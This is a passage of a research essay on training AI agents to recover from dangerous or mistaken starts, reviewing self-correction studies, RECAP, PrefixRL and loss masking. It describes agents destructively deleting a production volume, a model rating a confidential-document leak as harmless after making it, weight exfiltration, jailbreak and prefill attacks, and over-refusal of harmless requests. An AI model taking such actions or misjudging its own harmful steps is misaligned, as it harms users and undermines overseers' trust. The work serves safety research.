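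Larger models seem able to make such a comparison. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers forced Claude Opus 4.1 to answer with a random word and then asked whether it had meant to say it. It normally called the word an accident. When the researchers had added the word's internal representation to the model's activations before the forced answer, the model more often said it had intended the word. Adding the representation afterwards had no such effect. The model was answering a direct question and had no error to fix, so this shows that the necessary abilities exist but not that recovery training uses them.

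The alternative explanation is that natural errors are harder for the model that made them to catch. A model that gets a carry wrong may well get it wrong again when it checks, so it could have learned to check every step and still miss natural errors.

Multiplication can hardly separate these readings, because a small model has little way of checking a product except by calculating it again. Working out what it would have written is then the same as working out the right answer. Wu and colleagues added Sudoku partly for this reason, since checking a proposed move is much easier than finding one. Recognition fell further for Qwen2.5 on Sudoku than on multiplication, which favours the comparison rule. However, the word-for-word check covered only multiplication, so the injected Sudoku moves may have differed in kind from the natural ones, which weakens this evidence.

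Using a sibling's errors probably makes the results look better than using the model's own would. A model following the comparison rule would object to a sibling's error whenever it would have done that step differently. The clean-trained Qwen2.5 solved 92% of the multiplication problems, so its few errors may include many close calls that the other version would have got right. Some of the 78% recognition could come from those errors.

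### Models miss their own errors without any recovery training

Several studies found a similar gap in models that had not been trained with injected errors, which suggests that the comparison rule is not the whole explanation. The most careful comparison used medical image questions. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six open models judge wrong answers from all six. Each model judged in a fresh context without being told which model had written the answer. The analysis accounted for differences in how lenient each model was as a judge and in how convincing its errors were to all the models.

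All six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those odds, a model that accepted 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept 78% to 93% of its own. Hiding the wrong answer and having the model solve the question again did not help much, because the model gave the same error or a compatible one in 79% of cases. This is what the harder-errors reading predicts. The comparison rule would also make models accept their own answers, but nobody had rewarded these models for using it.

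A check worked better when it did not repeat the original judgement. Jin and colleagues had the model name the smallest visible difference between its answer and an alternative, then look for that difference without seeing either answer. This overturned 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers and 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones. In the disk example, an agent that asks itself again whether the volume looks like a test copy may reach the same wrong conclusion. Listing the processes writing to the volume would give it evidence it did not use in its first guess.

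Gemma 3 27B had the same difficulty with its own errors on trivia questions. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed the model its own answers and asked whether they were right. It endorsed 98% of the correct answers and 68% of the wrong ones. Its d′, a measure of how well it distinguished right answers from wrong ones (0 is chance), was 1.67. With wrong answers it had not written, its d′ was 2.57 if they were plausible and 5.08 if they were unrelated to the question. Gemma therefore caught errors more easily when they were less like something it might have written.

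Gemma still rejected about a third of its own wrong answers, which it would not have done if it only compared each answer with what it would have written. The probability Gemma originally assigned to an answer did not predict whether it would reject that answer. Its stated confidence did, and a classifier reading its internal activations just after the answer predicted rejection even better. All of these answers were the model's first choice, so their probabilities may have varied too little to be informative. But Gemma seems to have some way of judging answers besides this comparison. Recovery training could try to strengthen that ability, but it would probably need the model's own errors, because the comparison alone is enough to catch most inserted ones.

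Not all models have this weakness. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step-by-step checking in difficult mathematics, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions. However, GPT-5 was also worst at catching Gemini's errors, and it was more reliable on its own work than Gemini was on Gemini's. Gemini's errors may have been hard for any model to spot, so the comparison by Jin and colleagues, in which every model judged every other, is more convincing.

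### SCoRe and the limits of stored mistakes

A year before the injection study, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* that a model could get better at correcting a fixed set of mistakes while getting worse at correcting new ones. In their setup, the model attempts a problem, is told to fix any errors without being told whether there are any, and tries again.

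They first tried supervised training. They collected attempts at competition mathematics problems from Gemini 1.5 Flash, paired wrong attempts with right ones, and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. As training went on, the model got better at correcting first attempts sampled from the original model, and slightly better even on new problems, but it got worse at correcting the first attempts it now produced itself.

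The same model had written the fixed attempts before training, but a single round of fine-tuning was enough to make them a poor guide to its current mistakes. The remaining mistakes could also have become harder if training had removed the easy ones, but this probably explains little, because the model's first-attempt accuracy barely changed in the main comparison, from 52.6% to 52.4%.

In programming, the same kind of training raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model, from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the trained model revised its own programs, its second attempts were 1.8 percentage points less accurate than its first. Before training, its second attempts had been 3 points more accurate. The two tests differed in their programming problems as well as in the source of the errors.

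Their alternative, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning and samples both attempts from the current policy. Its first stage rewards the second attempt and penalises the model for changing how it makes the first. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. Fixing a wrong answer adds α to the reward, and spoiling a right one subtracts α. Without these measures, ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to make its first attempt as good as possible and then not change it. So practising on its own mistakes was not enough to teach the model to correct them.

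After SCoRe training, the model's second attempts at the programming problems were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than its first. It turned 15.2% of all the problems from wrong to right, compared with 4.3% after supervised training. But when the task was to fix programs written by PaLM 2, the two methods scored almost the same, with 60.6% for SCoRe and 59.8% for supervised training. A trainer who tested only on another model's mistakes would have seen hardly any difference between a method that taught self-correction and one that did not.

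This counts against the strongest version of the harder-errors reading, because the model was able to fix many more of its own errors than it did after supervised training. But SCoRe changed both the training method and the source of the mistakes, and both changes may have contributed to the improvement.

Imitating corrections can fail for reasons unrelated to who made the error. In a pilot, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) had a teacher with access to the solution write corrections after an error, then trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on the corrections that passed a check. The models became steadily better at predicting corrections on new questions, but when they had to continue from an error, they reached the right answer less often than models trained with the standard version of the method. The pilot tested only 25 questions for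 one model and 20 for the other. Poor imitation cannot fully explain the injection results, because the models in those experiments did write the corrections when the errors were injected.

### What Self-Correction Bench counts as an internal error

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests models on inserted errors that they didn't write, although its term "internal error" could suggest otherwise. It compares "internal" errors, which are inserted in the model's turn, with "external" errors, which are the same text in the user's turn. The errors came from simple edits to trivial answers, from GPT-4.1, or from a collection of other models' flawed solutions. Across 14 models without reasoning training, the comparison found an average "blind spot" of 64.5%.

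The blind spot compares how often the model reaches the right answer in the two cases:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

On school mathematics problems, for example, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's turn and 1.9% when it was in its own, a relative drop, or "blind spot", of 97%. The benchmark therefore measures the effect of whose turn contains the error, and Tsui claims only that.

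The result is a useful baseline for recovery training. Before that training, these models usually continued from an error inserted into their own turn, so they had no general habit of rejecting text they had not written. If a policy rejects inserted prefixes after recovery training, it probably learned to do so from the training.

Tsui also ran a separate test with errors that the models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these errors appeared in the user's turn, the models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Qwen2.5 7B, for instance, fixed 6.4% of its own errors on one set of problems, but with inserted errors in the user's turn it reached the right answer on 90% of the school problems and 58% of a harder set. However, the test used only problems that the model had already failed, and some may have been too hard for it whoever made the error, so the gap may be weaker support for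 the harder-errors reading than it appears.

The 64.5% figure does not apply to models that reason at length before answering, which now power most agents. Tsui found that the blind spot in these models was small and sometimes negative. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the other models' blind spot by 89.3% on average, and fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. These other models already had most of the ability to correct the inserted errors but needed prompting to use it.

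### From wrong sums to dangerous actions

The injection results are a reason for caution in agent training, but they do not predict how large the gap will be for agents. The models were tiny by current standards, they learned by imitation instead of from rewards, and the text after an error gave them no new information. An agent, by contrast, can get new information by running a command and reading the output. If the output shows that hundreds of customers are connected to the storage volume, the agent no longer has to rely on the assumption that led it to delete the volume.

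Feedback from tools doesn't make an agent's own errors easy to find. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, followed ten agents as they worked on command-line tasks and found the point at which each had a complete solution. The agents checked their work more than 99% of the time, but they detected only 61% of their wrong solutions on average and repaired 49% of those they detected. The study covered failures to complete a task, which involved no danger, and did not compare them with inserted failures.

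Luo and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B on prefixes from different sources. In every case, a stronger model, GLM-5.2, demonstrated the checks and repairs. The trained model solved 33.3% of the test tasks when the prefixes were its own, 31.5% and 31.8% when they came from two larger related models, and 29.2% when they came from GLM-5.2. The gap between 33.3% and 29.2% is only about four of the 89 tasks, and results varied by several points between runs. GLM-5.2 is also a much better agent, so its prefixes probably contained fewer mistakes to recover from. The result is therefore only weak evidence for what the arithmetic suggests.

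Agents may also be slow to recover because they judge their own actions leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the same action in a fresh context and in the conversation where they had taken it. In a fresh context, GPT-5 scored 0.99 at separating its working code changes from its failing ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.92 when it rated them in the next turn and 0.89 in the same turn. Claude Sonnet 4's score stayed at 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's changes in the same formats.

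The difficulty of the errors cannot explain this, because GPT-5 recognised them well in a fresh context. Placing the code in a model's own earlier turn made a large difference, while telling the model that it had written the code made little. The effect also appeared with harmful actions. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 after leaking it. The effect was usually weaker for another model's actions, though not always. An agent may therefore seem to recover more easily from a foreign prefix than from its own action, even when the danger is equally plain. Khullar and colleagues measured ratings, not attempts to undo anything, and did not study long agent runs.

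However, models resist some dangerous content no matter who wrote it, which is why Wang and colleagues avoided harmful prefills in their main experiments. Models don't resist a wrong digit in this way, so arithmetic experiments may exaggerate the problem for flagrant dangers, such as an agent copying its weights to an outside machine. Arithmetic is a closer match for the disk deletion, which looks like ordinary maintenance.

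How well the comparison reading applies to an agent also depends on why its mistakes are rare. Suppose the policy deletes the production volume once in 5,000 runs. It might have a very small chance of doing so on any server, because it occasionally samples an action it would normally reject. The deletion then differs from what the policy would usually do, much as an injected error does, so practice on foreign prefixes could carry over well. Alternatively, one server in 5,000 might have a misleading label that makes the policy delete the volume nearly every time. The deletion is then what the policy would usually do on that server, as with the natural errors in multiplication, and a policy that had learned to reverse only surprising actions would not reverse it.

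A trainer can test whether a recorded deletion was a slip or a systematic error by restoring the server to the moment before the delete command and sampling, say, 20 continuations. If only one deletes the volume, the original deletion was probably a slip. If 19 do, the policy has a systematic blind spot, and its success on inserted errors is little reason to expect it to recover from this one.

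## Using prefixes written by another model

The easiest way to get dangerous prefixes is to have another model write them. If a trainer wants 1,000 examples of a destructive deletion and the policy starts one only once in every 5,000 runs, collecting them from the policy would take about 5 million runs. A model with weak safety training will write something dangerous within a few attempts, and the trainer can choose the kind of danger. The trainer can also prepare these prefixes once, before training starts, and reuse them for later policies, whereas a policy's own mistakes stop matching its behavior as it learns.

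Another model wrote all of this text, so the policy could learn to recover when the writing is unfamiliar rather than when the prefix is dangerous. The main evidence on whether this happens comes from RECAP, which trains reasoning models to give safe answers, and PrefixRL, which trains them on hard mathematics. Neither involves agents that use tools.

### How RECAP works

Peng and colleagues published RECAP in October 2025 and revised the paper in August 2026. Their training set had 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that an over-cautious model might refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. RECAP inserts reasoning for half of the harmful requests, half of the harmless ones, and none of the mathematics problems.

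The inserted reasoning follows a harmful request, such as one for instructions on building a botnet, and starts working towards a harmful answer. DSQwen-7B, a reasoning model with weak safety training, wrote five versions for each request. The researchers kept one that a safety classifier labelled unsafe. If there was none, they kept the one the classifier scored as least likely to be safe. They then cut the text to its first 500 words.

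After a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, the inserted reasoning leads towards a refusal. The researchers fine-tuned DSQwen-7B on safety examples alone, which made it refuse many harmless requests too, and took the inserted text from the reasoning behind its refusals.

The policy then continues from the inserted reasoning 16 times, giving a final answer each time. The reward depends only on the final answer, which is scored for safety if the request was harmful and for helpfulness if it was harmless. Following the inserted reasoning gets a low reward in either case, so the policy has to override it to score well. Training updates the policy only on the tokens after the prefix.

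The main comparison is with DAPO, a version of GRPO that skips any prompt whose rollouts all succeed or all fail. RECAP uses the same algorithm and prompts, so the inserted reasoning is the only difference. The table gives results for DSLlama-8B, a Llama model that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The first three rows show the percentage of safe answers, and the last shows the percentage of helpful ones.

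| Test | Before training | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, unsafe reasoning inserted | 45.05 | 79.23 | 98.70 |
| Harmful requests, nothing inserted | 57.83 | 96.81 | 99.68 |
| WildJailbreak (disguised harmful requests), nothing inserted | 24.40 | 72.90 | 88.75 |
| XSTest (harmless requests), nothing inserted | 90.40 | 78.00 | 91.87 |

RECAP improved on DAPO by similar amounts with a larger model, DSQwen-14B. Scores rose from 80.51% to 98.08% with unsafe reasoning inserted and from 77.60% to 91.65% on WildJailbreak. The gain does not seem to depend on the automatic judge, since human raters who scored 250 responses judged 92.8% of RECAP's responses safe, compared with 82.0% of DAPO's.

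### Gains when nothing is inserted

The WildJailbreak result is the most informative one here because the policy wrote all of its own reasoning on that test. DSLlama-8B gained almost 16 percentage points over DAPO, whereas a policy that had learned only to change course when it saw another model's writing would have gained nothing. This is evidence that DSLlama-8B did not learn to respond to writing style alone.

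It is weaker evidence that the policy recovers from its own bad starts, because a policy that starts more safely has less to recover from. Peng and colleagues do report that the RECAP policy reconsidered partway through its reasoning on 74.2% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 43.9% for DAPO. In an example from another set of disguised requests, circled letters spelled out a request for a gun part. The policy decoded the letters, began discussing the part, then wrote "But wait" and moved towards a refusal. However, the 74.2% is the rate of reconsideration, not of successful recovery, and the policy may often have reconsidered before it had started on anything harmful.

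The test that came closest to having the policy write a dangerous start itself used GCG, an attack that adds a string of characters to the request, optimized to make the model begin its reasoning by agreeing to help. Under this attack, DSLlama-8B gave safe answers 88.08% of the time after RECAP and 70.96% after DAPO. Some of the difference may come from policies that agreed to help but then gave a safe answer, and some from policies that never agreed, but the score does not separate the two.

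In 68.9% of cases, the policy first reconsidered inserted reasoning after the first quarter of its own text. The researchers take this as a sign that the policy does more than detect where the inserted text ends. But this does little to rule out a style rule, because the inserted text stays in the context for the whole rollout and can influence any later token. A policy that reacts to that text could therefore do so late.

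### How many prefixes, how long, and in which direction

Peng and colleagues also varied the prefixes for DSLlama-8B. In these experiments, they left out the mathematics and inserted reasoning only after harmful requests. The table shows how the percentage of safe answers changed as the share of harmful requests with a prefix increased.

| Harmful training requests with a prefix | Test with unsafe reasoning inserted | WildJailbreak, nothing inserted |
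|---|---|---|
| 0% (DAPO) | 87.54 | 69.15 |
| 25% | 95.21 | 67.15 |
| 50% | 96.46 | 79.25 |
| 75% | 96.81 | 85.79 |
| 100% | 97.44 | 80.40 |

When every harmful request had a prefix, safety on WildJailbreak fell by about five points, while safety after inserted reasoning kept rising slightly. The researchers think the policy came to rely on the prefixes and did not learn to begin safe reasoning by itself. The drop is small enough to call for some caution, because two baselines without any prefixes, from different parts of these experiments, differ by almost six points on WildJailbreak, although they may have used different training requests.

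The 100% row also uses the confounded design described earlier, in which every harmful episode opens with foreign text and every harmless one contains only the policy's own text. A policy that strictly followed the foreignness rule would not have learned to refuse harmful requests without a prefix. But this policy answered 98.72% of plain harmful requests safely, up from 57.83% before training, and it outperformed DAPO on WildJailbreak. So it learned something about harm, even though noticing the foreign text would have been enough to earn the reward. This is probably RECAP's best evidence that foreign prefixes can teach a policy more than to react to foreign text.

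The result may not carry over to cases like the disk deletion, where the request is innocent and the danger becomes visible only when the agent finds out what the volume holds. A request for a botnet is plainly harmful from its first line, whoever wrote the reasoning after it, and the model already refused such requests more than half the time. Harm was an easy cue for RECAP's policy to learn, but in the disk example an agent may more easily learn to recognize who wrote the prefix than to recognize the danger.

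Lengthening the prefixes from 100 to 500 words raised safety on WildJailbreak from 73.85% to 83.71%, but at 700 words it fell to 80.55%. Helpfulness on harmless requests also dropped at 700 words, from 91.20% to 86.80% on XSTest. The researchers again suspect that the model relied too much on the inserted text, although safety on Fortress, another set of disguised requests, was highest at 700 words.

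Whether the prefix was safe or unsafe mattered far more. When the researchers inserted safe reasoning after harmful requests during training, the policy gave safe answers on only 33.85% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 63.40% when they inserted nothing and 89.50% when they inserted unsafe reasoning. Given a safe start, the policy could earn the reward by continuing it, so it got no practice at starting safely. Text from another model therefore helps only when the policy has to override it.

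### The source of the text

Changing the model that wrote the prefixes made almost no difference to safety. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with prefixes from DSQwen-7B and, in a separate run, with prefixes from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from another family. With unsafe reasoning inserted at test time, both policies gave safe answers 99.68% of the time, compared with 80.21% for DAPO. On WildJailbreak, the figures were 90.65% with the DSQwen prefixes, 89.88% with the Llama prefixes and 80.72% with DAPO.

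The inserted reasoning in the test came from DSQwen-1.5B, so the policy trained on Llama text was recovering from a model whose text it had not seen in training. The policy is therefore unlikely to have merely memorised one model's habits. It could still have learned to react to any text unlike its own, because the text from both training sources fit that description. DSQwen-7B belongs to the broader Qwen family, but it comes from an older Qwen generation and learned to reason from DeepSeek's data. If the policy had learned to react to any unfamiliar style, the two training sources should also have worked equally well.

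Settling the question would require training one group of policies on their own unsafe reasoning. No group was trained this way, and every prefix came from DSQwen-7B, DSQwen-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B or a published set of safe reasoning. Unsafe reasoning from the policy itself would have been easy to collect, at least at the start of training, when DSLlama-8B gave unsafe answers to 42% of plain harmful requests and 76% of the WildJailbreak prompts.

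### A rule that RECAP still rewards

RECAP inserts reasoning after both harmful and harmless requests, so a policy that refused whenever it saw another model's text would fail on the harmless ones. But all the inserted reasoning leads toward the wrong response, so a policy could still earn full reward by doing the opposite of what that reasoning suggests. The table compares these two shortcuts with a policy that judges the request itself.

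| Request and reasoning so far | Judges the request | Refuses after foreign text | Reverses foreign text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, foreign unsafe reasoning *(in training)* | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmless request, foreign over-cautious reasoning *(in training)* | Helps | Refuses | Helps |
| Harmful request, foreign safe reasoning *(not in training)* | Refuses | Refuses | Gives the harmful answer |
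| Harmful request, the policy's own unsafe reasoning *(increasingly rare in training)* | Refuses | Continues | Continues |

D now indicates reasoning that leads the wrong way, and it still nearly equals F, the indicator for foreign text. The policy's own reasoning can also go wrong, especially early in training, but this becomes rare as training succeeds.

The researchers' attacks on the trained policy don't show whether it learned the reversal rule or good judgement either. In one attack, they replaced the policy's entire reasoning with unsafe text, so that it could only write the final answer. DSLlama-8B still answered safely 98.08% of the time after RECAP, compared with 70.29% after DAPO. In another, they told the policy to start again and reinserted the unsafe text, up to three times, and safety fell only to 97.44%. These results are impressive against an attacker who inserts unsafe text,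 but the text was foreign and unsafe every time, so a policy that simply reversed it would also have passed.

A trainer could penalize the reversal rule by adding foreign prefixes that the policy should continue. For the disk agent, these might show another model correctly deleting expired build files, with the job almost finished. If a share s of the foreign prefixes are sound and reversing one of them lowers the reward by c, the reversal rule loses sc per foreign prefix on average. With s = 0.2 and c = 1, that is 0.2, a thousand times the 0.0002 that separated the two rules in the earlier example. The poor results with safe prefixes suggest keeping s fairly small, though that experiment used only safe prefixes. Even a good mixture would leave one shortcut, because a policy that recovers only from text that is both foreign and dangerous would still get full reward.

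### A test that reuses the training text

In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) trained DSQwen-14B, which Peng and colleagues had also trained, and a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. They trained both models using either RECAP or their own method, SARA, and ran each method with and without inserted reasoning. SARA rewards the policy for recognising harm early in its reasoning as well as for a safe answer.

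Their unsafe prefixes all begin with the same sentence, which introduces a detailed plan for carrying out the request. DSQwen-1.5B then writes the next 100 tokens. They generated the training and test prefixes the same way. A policy could therefore pass the prefilled test by learning to refuse whenever this sentence appears, and it would score the same as a policy that had learned to recognize the danger. The test by Peng and colleagues is harder to pass this way because its prefixes come from a different writer than the training prefixes.

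The results without a prefix are more useful. Each pair of numbers in the table shows how a score changed when the training included inserted reasoning. "Harm recognised" is the percentage of runs in which the agent, in at least one sentence of its reasoning, identified the request as harmful and used that as a reason to stop or refuse.

| Method and model size | Safe answers, prefix inserted | Harm recognised, prefix inserted | Safe answers, no prefix | Harm recognised, no prefix |
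|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP, 8 billion | 99.8 → 99.4 | 51.8 → 57.8 | 99.2 → 98.8 | 75.2 → 71.0 |
| RECAP, 14 billion | 92.7 → 99.0 | 53.7 → 70.9 | 96.6 → 96.6 | 81.6 → 75.8 |
| SARA, 8 billion | 92.1 → 97.4 | 62.9 → 75.1 | 97.8 → 95.4 | 89.0 → 72.8 |
| SARA, 14 billion | 90.2 → 95.9 | 76.4 → 77.0 | 95.2 → 95.0 | 90.2 → 80.4 |

Training with inserted reasoning did not increase the rate of safe answers when the test had no prefix, which seems to contradict the large WildJailbreak gains in the original RECAP experiments. This may be partly because the policies trained without prefixes already gave safe answers at least 95% of the time, leaving little room to improve. The prefixes were also much shorter than RECAP's usual 500 words. In the experiments on prefix length, 100-word prefixes raised safety on WildJailbreak by less than five points over DAPO.

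Recognition of harm had plenty of room to improve and shows a clearer pattern. In all four comparisons, training with prefixes made the policy recognise harm more often when a prefix was present and less often when it was absent. Some of the recognition may have come to depend on the familiar opening. The policy could also have had too little practice at starting its own reasoning, because half of its training prompts came with the start already written. These results are consistent with both explanations. In either case, a trainer who tested only with prefixes would miss the drop in recognition without them.

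The gap between reasoning and answers is a more serious problem for agents. With a prefix inserted, the smaller RECAP policy gave a safe final answer 99.4% of the time but recognised the harm in its reasoning only 57.8% of the time. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the prefix plans the sabotage of an airliner's navigation system. The RECAP policy keeps suggesting methods until the end of its reasoning and refuses only in its final answer. A late refusal is often good enough in a chat, where the user mainly relies on the answer. But an agent acts as it goes, and could have deleted the database by the time it writes a responsible final message. To adapt RECAP to agents, a trainer would have to base the reward on what the agent does during the run. The disk example does this by requiring the agent to cancel the deletion.

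### PrefixRL and transfer to unprefixed problems

*Reuse your FLOPs* offers stronger evidence that training a policy to continue from inserted text can change what it does without that text. For its method, PrefixRL, the researchers chose 1,000 math problems that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had failed to solve in 512 attempts. They kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each, then cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. The policy trained on the 3,000 resulting prefixes and the 1,000 original problems. A prefix usually helps once it includes the key idea. On the five problems the researchers examined closely, accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix included that idea, then jumped.

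On the original problems, the trained policy's accuracy was more than 45 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative, which fine-tuned the model on the correct solutions before ordinary reinforcement learning. Both used the same total amount of computing, including what was used to find the solutions. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the policy's single-attempt accuracy rose from 38.2% to 61.3%.

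In a further experiment, the researchers trained only on prefixed problems, and accuracy still improved on the original problems without prefixes. They call this back-generalization. Accuracy rose first for prefixes about as long as those in training, then for shorter ones, and finally for problems with no prefix. When training used only very long prefixes, accuracy on problems with no prefix took much longer to improve, rising only after about 800 training steps.

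The policy might simply have become better at finishing solutions, which would help whenever it reached a similar point on its own. To test this, the researchers tracked which theorems the policy mentioned as it trained on prefixes from a single problem. More than half of these prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and about 90% of the policy's continuations did too at first. During training, the policy used this theorem less and turned to another that it had mentioned in fewer than 2% of its early attempts. The same shift appeared near the beginning of solutions the policy wrote without a prefix, even though it had never trained on that part of a solution.

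This is encouraging for recovery training because the policy abandoned an approach that the inserted text had suggested, and the change carried over to its own work. However, the approach was only poor, not dangerous, and the prefixes still came from a correct solution.

Back-generalization also seems to depend on how closely the prefix is related to what follows. In one experiment, the prefix contained a different problem with its full solution. One problem was about a sports league in which every team must play the same number of games, and another was about friendships in a group of 300 people, but both reduce to the same kind of question about networks. When the policy trained on the league problem after reading the friendship problem, it solved the league problem in 63% of sets of four attempts and the friendship problem, which it had never trained on, in 60%. When it trained on the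 league problem alone, it solved the league problem in only 18%. Pairs of unrelated problems showed no such benefit.

The researchers speculate that transfer happens when the policy's internal state after a prefix resembles its state when it works alone. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that chat models process text they didn't write somewhat differently from their own. Prefixes written by another model might therefore transfer less well, though nobody has tested this link.

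With ordinary mixtures of prefixes, those from Qwen3-4B were about as effective for the Llama policy as Llama's own, on both the training problems and the AIME. However, training only on long Qwen prefixes did little to improve the Llama policy's performance without a prefix, even after 800 steps, whereas long Llama prefixes eventually produced a gain. Llama's prefixes helped a Qwen policy less than Qwen's helped Llama, probably because Llama was the weaker model and its solutions contained fewer useful ideas.

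The trouble with long foreign prefixes matters for agents because a dangerous action often comes late in a run, after many steps by the other model. *Reuse your FLOPs* recommends a broad range of lengths for cross-family prefixes. For an agent, this could mean starting some rollouts just after the first wrong assumption and others after the dangerous command.

PrefixRL also avoids the confound that makes recovery training difficult, which is that the right response usually depends on who wrote the prefix. Its policy earns reward for solving the problem with or without a prefix, so it does not need to distinguish another model's text from its own. PrefixRL therefore shows that a policy can transfer a skill from text it did not write to its own work, but only tests this where authorship does not predict the right response.

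### Why the theorem needs correct prefixes

The researchers prove that adding prefixed problems does not change which policies are best at the original ones. Let J(π) be the total expected reward of a policy π on the original problems, and P(π) its total expected reward on the prefixed ones. PrefixRL maximizes the sum:

J_pre(π) = P(π) + J(π)

The theorem assumes that every prefix comes from a correct solution, and that some policy μ among those the training could produce would write exactly these solutions. Each problem earns at most 1, so if there are M prefixed problems, P(π) is at most M and J_pre(π) is at most M + J(π). The policy μ solves every problem with or without a prefix, so it reaches M + J\*, where J\* is the best possible value of J. Any policy π̂ that maximizes J_pre must do at least as well as μ:

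M + J(π̂) ≥ J_pre(π̂) ≥ M + J\*

Subtracting M leaves J(π̂) ≥ J\*, so π̂ is also one of the best policies for the original problems.

A second theorem, for a variant of the algorithm, bounds how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. Part of the bound grows with the square root of the divergence between μ and the starting policy. This favours prefixes that the policy might have written itself, but the experiments with Qwen's text suggest that using another model's prefixes often does little harm in practice.

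Dangerous prefixes violate the assumption behind both theorems. A good policy would not write the deletion command, so no policy can serve as μ. The first proof still works if we assume that a single policy does as well as possible on both the ordinary tasks and the prefixed ones. Such a policy is guaranteed to exist when the prefixes are correct, but may not exist when they are dangerous.

Imagine a policy that cannot tell dangerous deletions from harmless ones and cancels any deletion with probability q. Each ordinary task is a harmless clean-up that earns 1 if the policy lets it finish. For each of these there are three dangerous prefixes, the same ratio as in PrefixRL, and each earns 1 if the policy cancels the deletion. The total expected reward is:

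3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q

Training therefore pushes q to 1. The policy then recovers from every dangerous prefix but also cancels every useful clean-up, so its reward on ordinary tasks falls to zero.

A policy that recognises danger avoids this conflict and earns the full reward of 4. A policy that follows the foreignness rule does too, if all the dangerous deletions are foreign and all the harmless ones are its own. The repaired theorem then holds for both policies, but it concerns only the average reward on ordinary tasks, so it does not guarantee that either policy would cancel a dangerous deletion it had started itself.

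## Leaving the forced tokens out of the loss

Inserting a dangerous prefix puts a delete command in the agent's own turn, so training could teach the policy to send that command as well as to recover from it. The usual safeguard, which RECAP and PrefixRL both use, is a loss mask, a list of zeros and ones marking which tokens contribute to the training update. The policy still reads the masked prefix, though, so it can still learn to recover only when the text doesn't look like its own writing.

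### The masked update

Suppose a rollout has T tokens and the first ℓ are forced. The mask m is 0 for those and 1 for the rest. In supervised training, the trainer supplies a good continuation, and the policy learns to imitate it by minimising its average surprise over the unmasked tokens:

L = −(1 / Σ mₜ) · Σ mₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

Here x is the user's request, yₜ is the token at position t, and y₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it, including the forced tokens. *WebDancer* (2025), which trains web-research agents, uses a loss of this form to leave out tool results. The mask applies to the divisor as well as the sum. If a 50-token recovery follows a 200-token prefix, dividing by all 250 tokens instead of the 50 unmasked ones would give each recovery token a fifth of its proper weight.

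In group-based reinforcement learning, each continuation i of a shared prefix has an advantage Aᵢ. The objective that Peng and colleagues maximise in RECAP starts its sum just after the prefix:

J = (1/N) · Σᵢ Σ₍ₜ>ℓ₎ min( rᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) Aᵢ )

N = Σᵢ (Tᵢ − ℓ)

The ratio rᵢₜ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. It starts at 1 and changes as training updates the policy. Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio far outside the range from 1 − ε_low to 1 + ε_high. N is the number of tokens written after the prefix. No term in the sum includes the probability of the delete command.

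### What an unmasked prefix teaches

Without the mask, supervised training treats the delete command as part of the answer to imitate, and it pushes hardest on the parts of the prefix that the policy was least likely to write itself. The gradient in *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) implies that the push on a token's logit, the raw score that determines its probability, is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. A token with probability 0.01 therefore gets a push 99 times as large as one with probability 0.99.

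In reinforcement learning, every token in a rollout normally gets the same advantage. If the policy cancels the deletion and earns a positive advantage, an unmasked update rewards both the cancellation and the delete command. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mask the prefixes they replay to coding agents because the replayed tokens would otherwise "inherit the advantage of the new rollout".

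### When the prefix terms cancel

The harm can be smaller when all the rollouts in a group share a prefix. Suppose four rollouts start from the same deletion. Two cancel it and have an advantage of +1, and two let it run and have an advantage of −1. Any given prefix token has the same context in all four rollouts, so its gradient g is also the same. If the trainer divides every term by a common number N, the prefix token's total contribution is:

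(1 + 1 − 1 − 1) · g / N = 0

This does not require equal numbers of successes and failures. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the advantages always sum to zero.

The original version of GRPO, however, divides each rollout's terms by that rollout's own length. Suppose the two recoveries are 400 tokens long, while the two failures run to 800 because the agent moves on to other volumes. The net weight on each prefix token, before averaging over the four rollouts, is then:

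1/400 + 1/400 − 1/800 − 1/800 = +0.0025

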